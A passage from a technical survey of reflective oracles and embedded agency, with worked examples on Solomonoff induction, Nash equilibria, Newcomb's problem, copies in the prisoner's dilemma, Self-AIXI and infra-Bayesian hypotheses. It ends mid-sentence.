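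*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomize, but treats the players as special objects outside the ordinary world. The paper instead puts the randomness into the oracle, so a player can be an ordinary program in another player's environment.

### The definition

A query to the oracle consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. T may flip coins and query the same oracle. Roughly, the query is whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may answer at random. Separate queries get independent answers, even if they are identical.

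The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with this same oracle. If T always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle may randomize only when p is exactly the probability of a 1. If T may run forever, the oracle can randomize over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.5, it may answer either way or randomize.

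### A machine that does the opposite

A machine can query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

| Oracle's probability of answering 1 | Machine's probability of outputting 1 | What the oracle must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | Always 0 |
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | Always 1 |
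| Exactly 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 | Anything |

The first two rows contradict themselves, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip.

Repeating the query doesn't restore the contradiction. Suppose the machine makes the query three times and outputs 1 only if all three answers are 0. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − q)³, and the only consistent value of q is about 0.206, where this probability is 1/2. The machine's output probability changes smoothly with q, so it can't jump across the threshold.

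A machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers has three consistent solutions. The oracle can always answer 0, always answer 1, or answer each half the time. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about what a machine will do.

### The countering environment becomes a coin

The prediction argument showed that the class cannot contain a hypothesis that perfectly predicts the countering sequence, because the mixture gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. With a reflective oracle, the countering environment is a machine that queries the oracle about the mixture's forecast, with p = 1/2, and emits the opposite of the answer. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the emitted bit is random, so this hypothesis no longer gives the data probability 1 and the contradiction disappears.

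Suppose the class contains this environment, with weight 1/8, and a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.9, with weight 7/8. In the first round, the coin contributes 7/8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.79 to the forecast for a 1, so the forecast is above 1/2 whatever the environment does, and the environment emits 0 for certain. The mixture gave that 0 a probability of 0.2125, of which the environment contributed 0.125, so the environment's weight rises to 0.125/0.2125 ≈ 0.59.

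In the second round, the coin contributes only 0.37 to the forecast probability of a 1. The environment cannot be certain to emit 1, because the forecast would then be 0.96 and it would have to emit 0. It cannot be certain to emit 0 either, because the forecast would be 0.37 and it would have to emit 1. The only consistent solution is for it to emit 1 with probability 0.22, which makes the forecast exactly 1/2. If the bit turns out to be 0, the environment's weight rises to 0.92, and it emits 1 in the next round with probability 0.46.

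The environment's weight more than doubles in each round in which it counters the forecast with certainty. Once its weight is at least 1/2, the environment can no longer do this, and as the weight approaches 1, the environment becomes a fair coin. In their work on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues state that a predictor built this way converges to perfect forecasts in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute, including this one. The perfect forecast here is 1/2, so the predictor still loses one bit per round, but no forecaster can do better against a fair coin.

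### The randomized solution to the 0.3 example

In the action argument, a countering environment gave a reward of 1 for the action the agent's policy did not take, and a rival hypothesis gave a reward of 0.3 for A and 0 for B. When each had weight 0.5, no deterministic policy was consistent with the agent's beliefs.

Now suppose the countering environment contains a predictor that runs the agent's program with the same oracle, and pays 1 for the action that this run does not choose. The oracle randomizes separately for each query, so the predictor draws its own independent sample of the policy. If the agent takes A with probability a, its actions are worth

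A: 0.5 × (1 − a) + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 − 0.5a

B: 0.5 × a

The agent's program doesn't calculate a. It uses a second machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of A − value of B + 1) / 2

and queries the oracle about that machine with p = 1/2. It takes A if the answer is 1 and B if the answer is 0. If a were above 0.65, B would be worth more, so the oracle would always answer 0 and a would be 0. If a were below 0.65, the oracle would always answer 1 and a would be 1. The only consistent solution is a = 0.65, which makes both actions worth 0.325.

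The solution changes with the weight of the countering environment:

| Weight of the countering environment | Probability of A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent begins to randomize at a weight of about 0.23, the point at which the deterministic policy stopped being consistent.

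The result depends on the predictor drawing its sample independently of the agent. At w = 0.5, its sample matches the agent's action with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. If the predictor could reproduce the agent's random choices exactly, the countering environment would give a reward of 0 for both actions.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The solutions above deal with a few queries at a time. A reflective oracle has to answer all queries consistently, including queries about machines that query the oracle about other machines. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists with a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some object is left unchanged by a given operation. The proof uses two infinite tables:

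1. The first table lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. The second lists each machine's probability of outputting 1, and treats a machine partway through its run as a separate machine.
2. Revise the first table using the second. If a machine's probability is above the query's p, the oracle's entry becomes 1, and if it is below p, the entry becomes 0. If the two are equal, the entry may be any number from 0 to 1.
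3. Revise the second table by running each machine for one step. After an ordinary step, a machine gets the entry of the state it moves to. After a coin flip or an oracle query, it gets the average of the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. A machine that stops with 0 or 1 gets that number.
4. Look for a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted revisions.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that every average of two permitted revisions also be permitted, which holds because the oracle can randomize. If the oracle could only answer 0 or 1 with certainty, the values between them would not be permitted, and there would be no solution for the machine that does the opposite.

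Economists use the same kind of theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give consistent answers to a finite list of queries. The machines in these queries can only make queries from the same list. If there are n queries and each machine makes at most B of them, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. For each query, one player receives a payoff of p if it chooses 0, and an average payoff equal to the machine's probability of outputting 1 if it chooses 1. It therefore chooses 1 when that probability is above p. Other players copy these choices to provide independent samples for repeated queries. The machine that makes one query and does the opposite needs three players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will find answers for such a finite list.

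### Finding the oracle by tree search

The fixed-point proof doesn't say how to calculate the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure whose answers converge to those of a reflective oracle:

1. Put all possible queries in a numbered list.
2. At level k, consider only the first k queries. A candidate gives each one a probability of answering 1, chosen from the multiples of 2^−k.
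3. Run the machines in these queries for at most k steps. Stop a machine if it makes a query beyond the first k, and allow for rounding in the candidate's answers. This gives lower bounds on how often each machine outputs 0 and 1.
4. Reject the candidate if these lower bounds already show that an answer breaks one of the two conditions.
5. If the candidate passes, extend it to level k + 1, where each earlier answer may move by at most 2^−(k+1). If no extension passes, go back and try another candidate.

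Suppose the machine that does the opposite is among the first three queries and finishes within three steps. At level 3, the possible probabilities of answering 1 are multiples of 1/8, and the rounding allowance is 1/16. If a candidate answers 1 with probability 3/8, the machine outputs 1 at least 1 − 3/8 − 1/16 = 9/16 of the time. This is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain, and the search rejects the candidate. A candidate that answers 1 with probability 5/8 fails in the same way. If the probability is 1/2, the lower bounds for both outputs are 7/16. Neither is above 1/2, so the candidate passes.

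Since a reflective oracle exists, some chain of candidates passes at every level. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. The answers therefore eventually stop changing, which makes the oracle limit computable.

### Why it cannot decide halting

You can't always find out whether a program stops by querying the oracle about a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it finishes. If the program stops, the oracle answers 1 to a query about this machine with p = 1/2. If the program never stops, the machine outputs nothing and the definition allows either answer, so the oracle may still answer 1.

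Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method of deciding halting works with every reflective oracle. Suppose some machine could use any reflective oracle to decide halting, and was right more than half the time. You could then query the oracle about this machine with p = 1/2 and always get the right answer. With the limit computable oracle from the tree search, a program could therefore find out whether the search's estimates will change again, and so calculate how likely the oracle is to answer 1 to any query.

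You could now write a machine that calculates this probability to within 1/3 for a query about itself, then outputs the opposite of the likelier answer. The machine always gives the same output, so the oracle has to answer the query with certainty. The machine's estimate therefore identifies the oracle's answer, and its output contradicts it. Such a machine can't exist, so neither can the method for deciding halting. An ordinary query avoids the contradiction because it returns only one random answer, not its probability.

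### Building the class

**Completing the machines.** A machine that may stop producing output leaves some probability unassigned, and Leike and colleagues use the oracle to assign it. They use binary search to find the value of p at which the oracle's answer switches from 1 to 0, and take that value as the completed probability of a 1. If the oracle randomizes during the search, they average the points where the search might end. For the machine with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, the completed probability of a 1 is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

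Fallenstein and colleagues give a program that draws a bit with the completed probability. It queries the oracle with p = 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer, and on tails it moves to p = 1/4 or p = 3/4, depending on the answer, and repeats. If the oracle's answer switches at p = 0.3, the successive answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. It needs two queries on average, and it finishes with probability 1 even if the original machine would have run forever.

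The class consists of all environments that these completed machines generate. It includes every computable environment.

Fallenstein and colleagues show how a machine with the oracle can draw the mixture's next bit. The machine picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior and keeps it with probability equal to the probability of the history under that hypothesis. If it doesn't keep the hypothesis, it starts again. Otherwise, it draws the next bit from that hypothesis.

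In the two-button machine, the prior was 1/4 for generous and 3/4 for stingy. After a reward from the left button, the procedure draws and accepts the generous hypothesis with probability 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the stingy one with probability 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.225. Each makes up half of the accepted draws, matching the posterior calculated earlier.

A machine with the oracle can therefore produce the mixture, so it is in the class. The inequality that makes realizability useful also holds for the mixture, so the usual guarantees apply to every environment in the class.

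The oracle lets a program approximate every probability in the class to any precision, so it can also approximate the value of each action. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewards more than 44 steps ahead contribute less than 1 percent of the total possible value. But approximation alone can't settle exact ties when the agent chooses between actions, an obstacle Leike and Hutter also found for AIXI.

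The agent handles ties with the same comparison query as in the 0.3 example. If one of two actions is better, the oracle must indicate it. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, and both answers are optimal. With more than two actions, the program compares each new action with the best one so far. A program with the oracle can therefore also compute an optimal policy, although that policy may have to randomize. A deterministic optimal policy exists too, but the program typically can't compute it.

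An environment in the class can now run one or more agents that use a mixture over the same class, and each agent has a hypothesis for the others. Leike and colleagues prove this for every lower semicomputable prior over the class. With the oracle from the tree search, the mixture and the optimal policy are both limit computable.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because some of its randomized policies have no deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues construct one that, in each round t, queries the oracle about the t-th machine's next action and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is the t-th machine for some t, so in round t it takes an action that the constructed policy never takes in that round.

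Foster and Young's theorem also does not apply to this class, because the class has only countably many environments, so payoffs cannot vary continuously. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle determines how machines that may not stop are completed, and so can change the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

### What the 2025 paper corrected and extended

Kalai and Lehrer's original problem concerned Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and so did not formulate or prove a solution to this problem entirely correctly. It suggested that its oracle would meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't construct the necessary class of policies. It also claimed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which isn't required.

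The 2025 paper constructs the class and a mixture policy that belongs to it. The sampling procedure described above needs prior weights that a program can calculate, but the usual weights that favour short programs can only be approximated from below and may add up to less than one. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that obtains its own code through the recursion theorem. It avoids an infinite regress by using the oracle, instead of running itself, to find the probability that its completed version gave to the past. It then uses this probability to scale its next forecast.

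They prove that if every player uses this mixture as a prior over the others' policies and plays optimally, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, without any added exploration. For unknown games, they still rely on Thompson sampling and also require the prior weights to be computable and sum to one, since otherwise the agent might sample and get no hypothesis.

The oracle also changes. The 2016 definition covers only machines that output 0 or 1. With three or more symbols, an oracle that treated each symbol separately might complete a machine that never stops by giving three symbols a probability of 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require each symbol to have a single switching point and the points to sum to one. They also introduce a typed oracle, which completes probabilities for actions and observations separately. Two separate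 oracles wouldn't work, because each would have to answer questions about machines that use the other. The tree search still works under these stricter conditions.

The paper also applies the class to *Self-AIXI*, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions with a mixture over policies instead of planning them, then chooses the best next action given that prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy class contained its own policy, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective-oracle class contains a Self-AIXI policy, though they leave some gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like an agent that plans.

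### What the solution costs

Choosing a different reflective oracle can change which environments are in the class, whereas choosing a different reference machine for AIXI changes only the weights of its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any environment, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle puts it in the class. The oracle can encode the environment's probabilities in its answers about a machine that never stops, because the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't constrain those answers. Some reflective oracles therefore contain the answers to the halting problem, although no single method for reading them works with all reflective oracles.

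No single reflective oracle gives a class that contains every environment, since there are only countably many machines. The class contains all computable environments whichever reflective oracle is used, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether any other environments belong to it under every reflective oracle.

**All parties have to share one oracle.** Suppose two agents get a reward only if they choose the same side of a coin. Under one reflective oracle both choose heads, and under another both choose tails. If each agent uses a different one of these oracles, one chooses heads and the other chooses tails, each certain that the other will make the same choice, and neither gets a reward. They might not learn from this, because a policy computed with one oracle may be outside the class defined by the other.

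Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but find it hard to justify for people. They argue that people have roughly comparable computing power and that their reasoning about each other has to end somewhere, so a reflective oracle could model how it ends. But this argument doesn't explain why everyone's reasoning would end at the same solution. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle may be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

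The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that predicts itself, since it can use the same oracle for its own policy and for its environment. The true environment only has to be in the class, which includes every computable environment, so it doesn't have to consult an oracle.

**There is no practical algorithm.** The tree search has 729 candidates at level 3 and about 10^30 at level 10, and level 10 covers only ten queries. If you stop the search at a fixed level, the resulting agent is an ordinary program, so the prediction argument applies to it again.

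Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical, but argue that it might lead to practical methods because computable approximations exist. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealization by arguing that a model with unlimited computation can help separate the difficulties real agents face because their computing power is limited from those they face because they are part of their environment.

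When presenting the version for Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. A real system that predicts other predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of a program it can't finish running.

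## Working out how reflective-oracle agents treat predictors and copies

With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypothesis class can include predictors and copies of the agent, but agents with action-conditioned models and agents with joint models can make opposite choices in the same game. An action-conditioned model takes the agent's next action as an external input, while a joint model also predicts that action.

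### Three games for an action-conditioned agent

Fallenstein and colleagues write the agent's world as a program that contains the agent's program. To evaluate an action, the agent considers a version of this world in which the action replaces its own program's output and everything else runs as before. For a robot, this would mean overwriting the output signal of its decision-making component. The agent therefore follows causal decision theory. It compares two actions with one query to the oracle, as in the 0.3 example.

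When the world contains a predictor or another player, "everything else" includes that party's program. Let q be the probability that the other party forecasts one-boxing, cooperates or shows heads, depending on the game. The payoffs are the same as before, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in matching pennies.

| Game | Value of one action | Value of the other | What the agent does | Average payoff |
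|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxing: 1,000,000q | Two-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000 | Always two-boxes | 1,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Cooperating: 3q | Defecting: 1 + 4q | Always defects | 1 |
| Matching pennies, for the player who wants to match | Heads: q | Tails: 1 − q | Shows each side half the time | 0.5 |

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program with the same oracle and fills the box if that run one-boxes. Then q, the probability that the box is full, is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The agent holds q fixed when it compares the two actions, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for every q. The oracle therefore has to select two-boxing every time, which makes q zero and leaves the box empty. An agent that always one-boxed would get 1,000,000. As with AIXI, this result assumes that the agent gives almost no weight to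 hypotheses in which the box's contents depend on the action itself.

Against a copy, defecting is worth 1 + q more than cooperating, so both copies defect.

In matching pennies, let q be the probability that the player who wants to mismatch shows heads. If q is above 1/2, the player who wants to match always shows heads, so the other player always shows tails, which makes q zero. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so q must be exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, the matching player's probability of heads is also 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

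An opponent with the oracle can find out the agent's probabilities but not its next move. Ten queries narrow the agent's probability of heads to a range about 0.001 wide. The agent chooses its move with a new query, and the oracle answers each query independently, so an opponent that runs the agent's program gets a separate random answer, which agrees with the agent's move only half the time.

Whether an agent defects against a copy also depends on whose output the model replaces with the action being evaluated. Fallenstein and colleagues' general definition requires only that the model produce the real outcome for the action the agent takes. If the agent always takes the same action, a model that replaces both copies' outputs also meets this requirement. Under that model, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates. For games, however, Fallenstein and colleagues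 specify that the action replaces only one player's output.

### How the oracle selects an equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if every player in a game uses this comparison, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle for their queries. Every reflective oracle therefore leads the agents to play some Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

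The choice of oracle can thus change the agents' payoffs. In the earlier game, where two agents get 2 each if both choose a and 1 each if both choose b, agents with the same code average 2, 1 or 2/3 each, depending on the oracle. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, no oracle makes these agents cooperate, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their agents' behaviour to *self-ratification*, a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. Bell and colleagues use a similar condition for policies. An action ratifies itself if it still has the best consequences after you update on taking it. With an accurate predictor, only two-boxing ratifies itself, and in matching pennies only tossing a coin does.

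### Learning to play a known game

These equilibria assume that the players' models contain one another's actual programs. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem covers players who start out uncertain about each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues set out its conditions:

- The players repeat the same game. Each knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves.
- Each player has separate beliefs about each opponent and always plays a best response to those beliefs.
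- Any event with positive probability in the actual play also has positive probability under each player's beliefs.

For any small positive ε, play then eventually comes, with probability 1, within ε of the play in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The reflective-oracle class supplies beliefs that meet the third condition. Players don't need to know their opponents' payoffs, and knowing them wouldn't help, since players don't assume that their opponents play well.

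Before play converges, players may exploit each other's habits. Wyeth and colleagues note that a Bayesian player whose opponent in rock-paper-scissors has mostly chosen rock may well choose paper instead of randomizing. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round eventually show each side about half the time.

Bayesian players come to randomize even though each always has a deterministic best response. This is possible because that response may lie outside the class, in which case the opponent's beliefs needn't cover it.

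If the players care about later rounds, the theorem refers to equilibria of the whole repeated game. There may be many, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players may defect forever, or both may cooperate because each expects a defection to bring permanent retaliation. Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so defecting gains nothing if γ is at least 1/2. An action-conditioned agent can therefore cooperate with its copy for ordinary causal reasons, because its move now affects the copy's later moves.

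The players' beliefs about untried moves can still be wrong. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both players cooperate forever, which is worth 30 to each, because they expect permanent retaliation if they defect. If one player would in fact forgive a single defection, the other could defect once and get 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. Neither finds this out, because nobody defects. Their play matches that of a Nash equilibrium even though at least one player's strategy isn't a best response to what the other would do.

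### Learning an unknown game

Bayesian players who also have to learn the rules may never converge, as in the matching pennies example with dogmatic priors. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis and for a while follows the best policy for it. They prove that if all agents do this over the reflective-oracle class, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

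The agent must follow each drawn hypothesis long enough to cover all but a fraction of its remaining discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, this takes 7 rounds if the fraction is 1/2 and 22 if it is 1/10. The fraction has to shrink towards zero, so the agent must follow later hypotheses for longer.

This theorem covers far more situations than Kalai and Lehrer's. The game doesn't have to repeat, and each agent sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the agents don't have to know at first that other agents exist. Each agent's prior is over whole environments, so it can include environments where the opponents collude with each other.

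However, the Thompson sampling result is weaker on timing than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, under which play eventually stays close to that of an equilibrium. With Thompson sampling, an agent is very likely to be playing well at any late time, but it may still have occasional lapses, which become less likely as time passes. Neither result bounds how long convergence takes.

Leike and colleagues add that the agents generally don't learn to respond well in situations they never reach. The researchers consider this unavoidable because an agent can't learn about parts of an unknown environment that it doesn't interact with. By contrast, agents that know the game and one another's policies from the start can choose policies that are optimal even in situations they never reach.

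### Self-AIXI and its beliefs about itself

All these agents either plan their later actions or follow a plan made for one hypothesis. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions with a mixture over policies, and predicts the environment's responses with a separate mixture over environments.

Wyeth and colleagues connect this design with a common technique in reinforcement learning. Searching through plans takes a lot of computation, so developers train a model to imitate the search results and use it to guide later searches. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with its model of itself.

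Self-AIXI's policy depends on its policy mixture, which must give positive probability to that policy. Wyeth and colleagues meet this requirement with a reflective oracle. A program with the oracle can approximate both the policy mixture and the environment mixture, and it can compare actions using the same kind of query that finds an optimal policy. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in the class that the policy mixture covers.

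Self-AIXI can therefore learn to predict its own actions in the situations it reaches. It is less clear whether it eventually acts as well as an agent that plans, because Catt and colleagues' 2023 argument relies on an assumption called "reasonable off-policy", which nobody has shown to hold for any choice of the two classes.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example where the assumption fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. The agent's model of itself gives probability 0.9 to staying, 0.04 to jumping in and swimming, and 0.06 to jumping in and sinking.

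If the agent jumps, its probability of swimming is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, so jumping is worth 0.4 and the agent stays on the island. An agent that planned both steps would jump and then swim. Because the self-predicting agent never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

### Wyeth's evidential agent

Wyeth proposes an agent with a single joint mixture over histories of actions, observations and rewards, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward given the history and that action, so it treats its choice as evidence about the world as well as about its later behaviour. The oracle guarantees that the agent's hypothesis class contains its own policy, a guarantee joint AIXI lacks, so the usual convergence results apply to its forecasts.

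An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it doesn't fully control them. In one of Wyeth's examples, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site can flip bits in a cleanup robot's memory and make it misbehave. Suppose entering a room is worth 0.9 if the robot does its job and 0 if it misbehaves, and staying out is worth 0.5. If the robot misbehaves 60 percent of the time, entering is worth only 0.36 on average. AIXI would keep entering because it always plans to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn how often it misbehaves and stay out.

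But the evidential agent has the same trouble as Self-AIXI on the island. Wyeth looked for a condition under which it would do nearly as well as an agent that plans. His condition, *self-trust*, is that the agent assigns probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, to the combination of the true environment and its own policy. He published a proof that this is enough when the environment is deterministic, but later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. He doubts the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special choice of oracle might repair the result.

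The island example shows that an agent can correctly predict its own action and still be wrong about what it would do after a different one. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that it stays on the island and 0.001 to the hypothesis that it jumps and sinks. Jumping would refute the first hypothesis and leave the second with all the weight, so the agent values jumping at 0. It stays, as it was almost certain it would, and gets 0.5. Yet if it did jump, it would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim.

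Wyeth also shows that a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures like Self-AIXI's differ by at most a constant factor if their hypotheses have a reflective oracle. With enough evidence, a joint model can learn that the agent is separate from its environment, and separate models can approximately learn that it isn't. But a single round against a copy may provide too little evidence to outweigh that factor. Wyeth hasn't studied such games, though he suggests they would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

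### Similar agents and short programs

Meulemans and colleagues study games between similar agents. They give the agents joint models and call the hypotheses in these models universes. An agent treats its own choice as evidence about other agents that may decide similarly, and it doesn't need to see their code to do this.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* instead accounts for the true similarities between the agents, and is meant as a counterpart to a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose priors contain a grain of truth eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. To obtain such priors,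 they use a class with reflective oracles that includes every computable universe.

Reflective-oracle agents have a prior that favours short programs, so each agent expects others to resemble it. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of this size then takes about 2,000 bits. If both run the same program, the description can include it once and add perhaps 20 bits to specify that it runs in two places. The universe with copies therefore starts with 2^980 times the weight of a universe with any particular pair of unrelated programs. If the second agent is a variant that takes 100 more bits to describe, the advantage is still 2^880.

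Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive *mutual information*, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They add that agents can be similar without a shared origin, because separate systems may reach the same solution to a task.

### When a joint model leads to cooperation

Positive mutual information may be too small to change a decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent believes the other player will make the same move as it does with probability s, whichever move it chooses. Then

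cooperating is worth 3s

defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

The agent cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If it is certain the moves will match (s = 1), cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. At s = 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2, so it defects.

An agent can reach such a value of s because it is uncertain about its own policy. Suppose it knows that the other player is a copy and that each copy randomizes separately. Suppose it also gives equal weight to two hypotheses: each copy cooperates with probability 0.9, or each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first hypothesis becomes more likely, and the probability that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so the agent cooperates.

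Once the agent has learned that the true probability is 0.9, its choice is no longer evidence about the copy, which cooperates with probability 0.9 either way. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so the agent defects. The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. While the agent is unsure whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, one-boxing is worth 820,000 and two-boxing 181,000. Once it knows that the probability is 0.9, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing. This agrees with Hoang's condition, under which an agent one-boxes only if the predictor knows something about its choice that the agent doesn't.

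So if two copies randomize separately, no policy that mixes cooperation and defection remains the best choice once the agent knows it exactly. That leaves always cooperating and always defecting. Whether either is stable depends on what the agent believes about the action it never takes:

| What the agent always does | What it believes about doing the opposite | Value of its usual action | Value of the opposite | Does it keep to its policy? |
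|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | The copy would defect too | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Cooperates | The copy would still cooperate | 3 | 5 | No |
| Defects | The copy would cooperate too | 1 | 3 | No |
| Defects | The copy would still defect | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Two copies can therefore get 3 each or 1 each, and both outcomes can be best responses to the agents' own beliefs.

Even a small rate of independent errors can undermine cooperation. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that both copies cooperate by design, but that each malfunctions separately and defects once in a thousand rounds. It assigns a probability of one in a million to both copies defecting by design. If it defects, by far the most likely explanation is its own malfunction, in which case the other copy is almost certainly still cooperating. Defecting is then worth almost 5, so the agent defects on purpose. Random exploration has the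 same effect if each copy explores separately.

### Whether a choice should count as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should count its choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, because the similarities are real and a causal agent ignores them. Two identical agents will make the same move, and both do better if they reason from this fact. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's.

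The two sides compare different things. A pair of identical agents earns more if both cooperate than if both defect, but an agent earns more by defecting if its copy's move is held fixed. Evidential reasoning doesn't always lead to higher earnings, though, as the kitten problem showed.

An agent may also be wrong about how similar another player is. If it believes that s = 0.9, it expects 2.7 from cooperating. But if the other player defects whatever the agent does, the agent gets 0 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting. A prior that favours short programs makes this mistake more likely at first, because it gives similar agents more weight before there is any evidence of similarity. The agent can correct the mistake if it sees the other player's moves over enough rounds, but not in a single round.

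Beliefs about actions the agent never takes are harder to correct. An action-conditioned agent can have false beliefs about what such an action would cause. An agent with a joint model also has to explain why it would take the action, and the explanation affects what it expects from others. A reflective-oracle mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But once an action is very unlikely, the agent's expectations about it come from hypotheses that otherwise have almost no weight. Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its future decisions, and he leaves open what it would then believe about the alternatives. A designer who wants two copies to cooperate would have to choose a prior under which an unexpected defection suggests that both have defected. If neither copy ever defects, experience won't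 correct a badly chosen prior.

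## Replacing exact hypotheses with sets of environments

Reflective oracles give the agent an exact hypothesis for its predictor, but nobody can build such an oracle. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* so that the agent doesn't need an exact hypothesis. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. The agent doesn't have to model its predictor exactly, as long as the set includes the environment containing that predictor.

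### What a set can state

Suppose a device emits one bit per round. In each round, the agent can guess the next bit or abstain. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.3 for abstaining. The device emits 0 in every odd-numbered round. In even-numbered rounds it may do anything, including running the agent's program and emitting the opposite of the agent's guess.

A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the even-numbered bits. If the agent treats them as tosses of a fair coin, it expects 0.5 from naming a bit, so it never abstains. If the device counters it, the agent gets 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, an average of 0.5. No sequence of bits refutes the coin hypothesis, so the agent can go on this way forever.

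An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all environments that emit 0 in odd-numbered rounds. It values a policy π at

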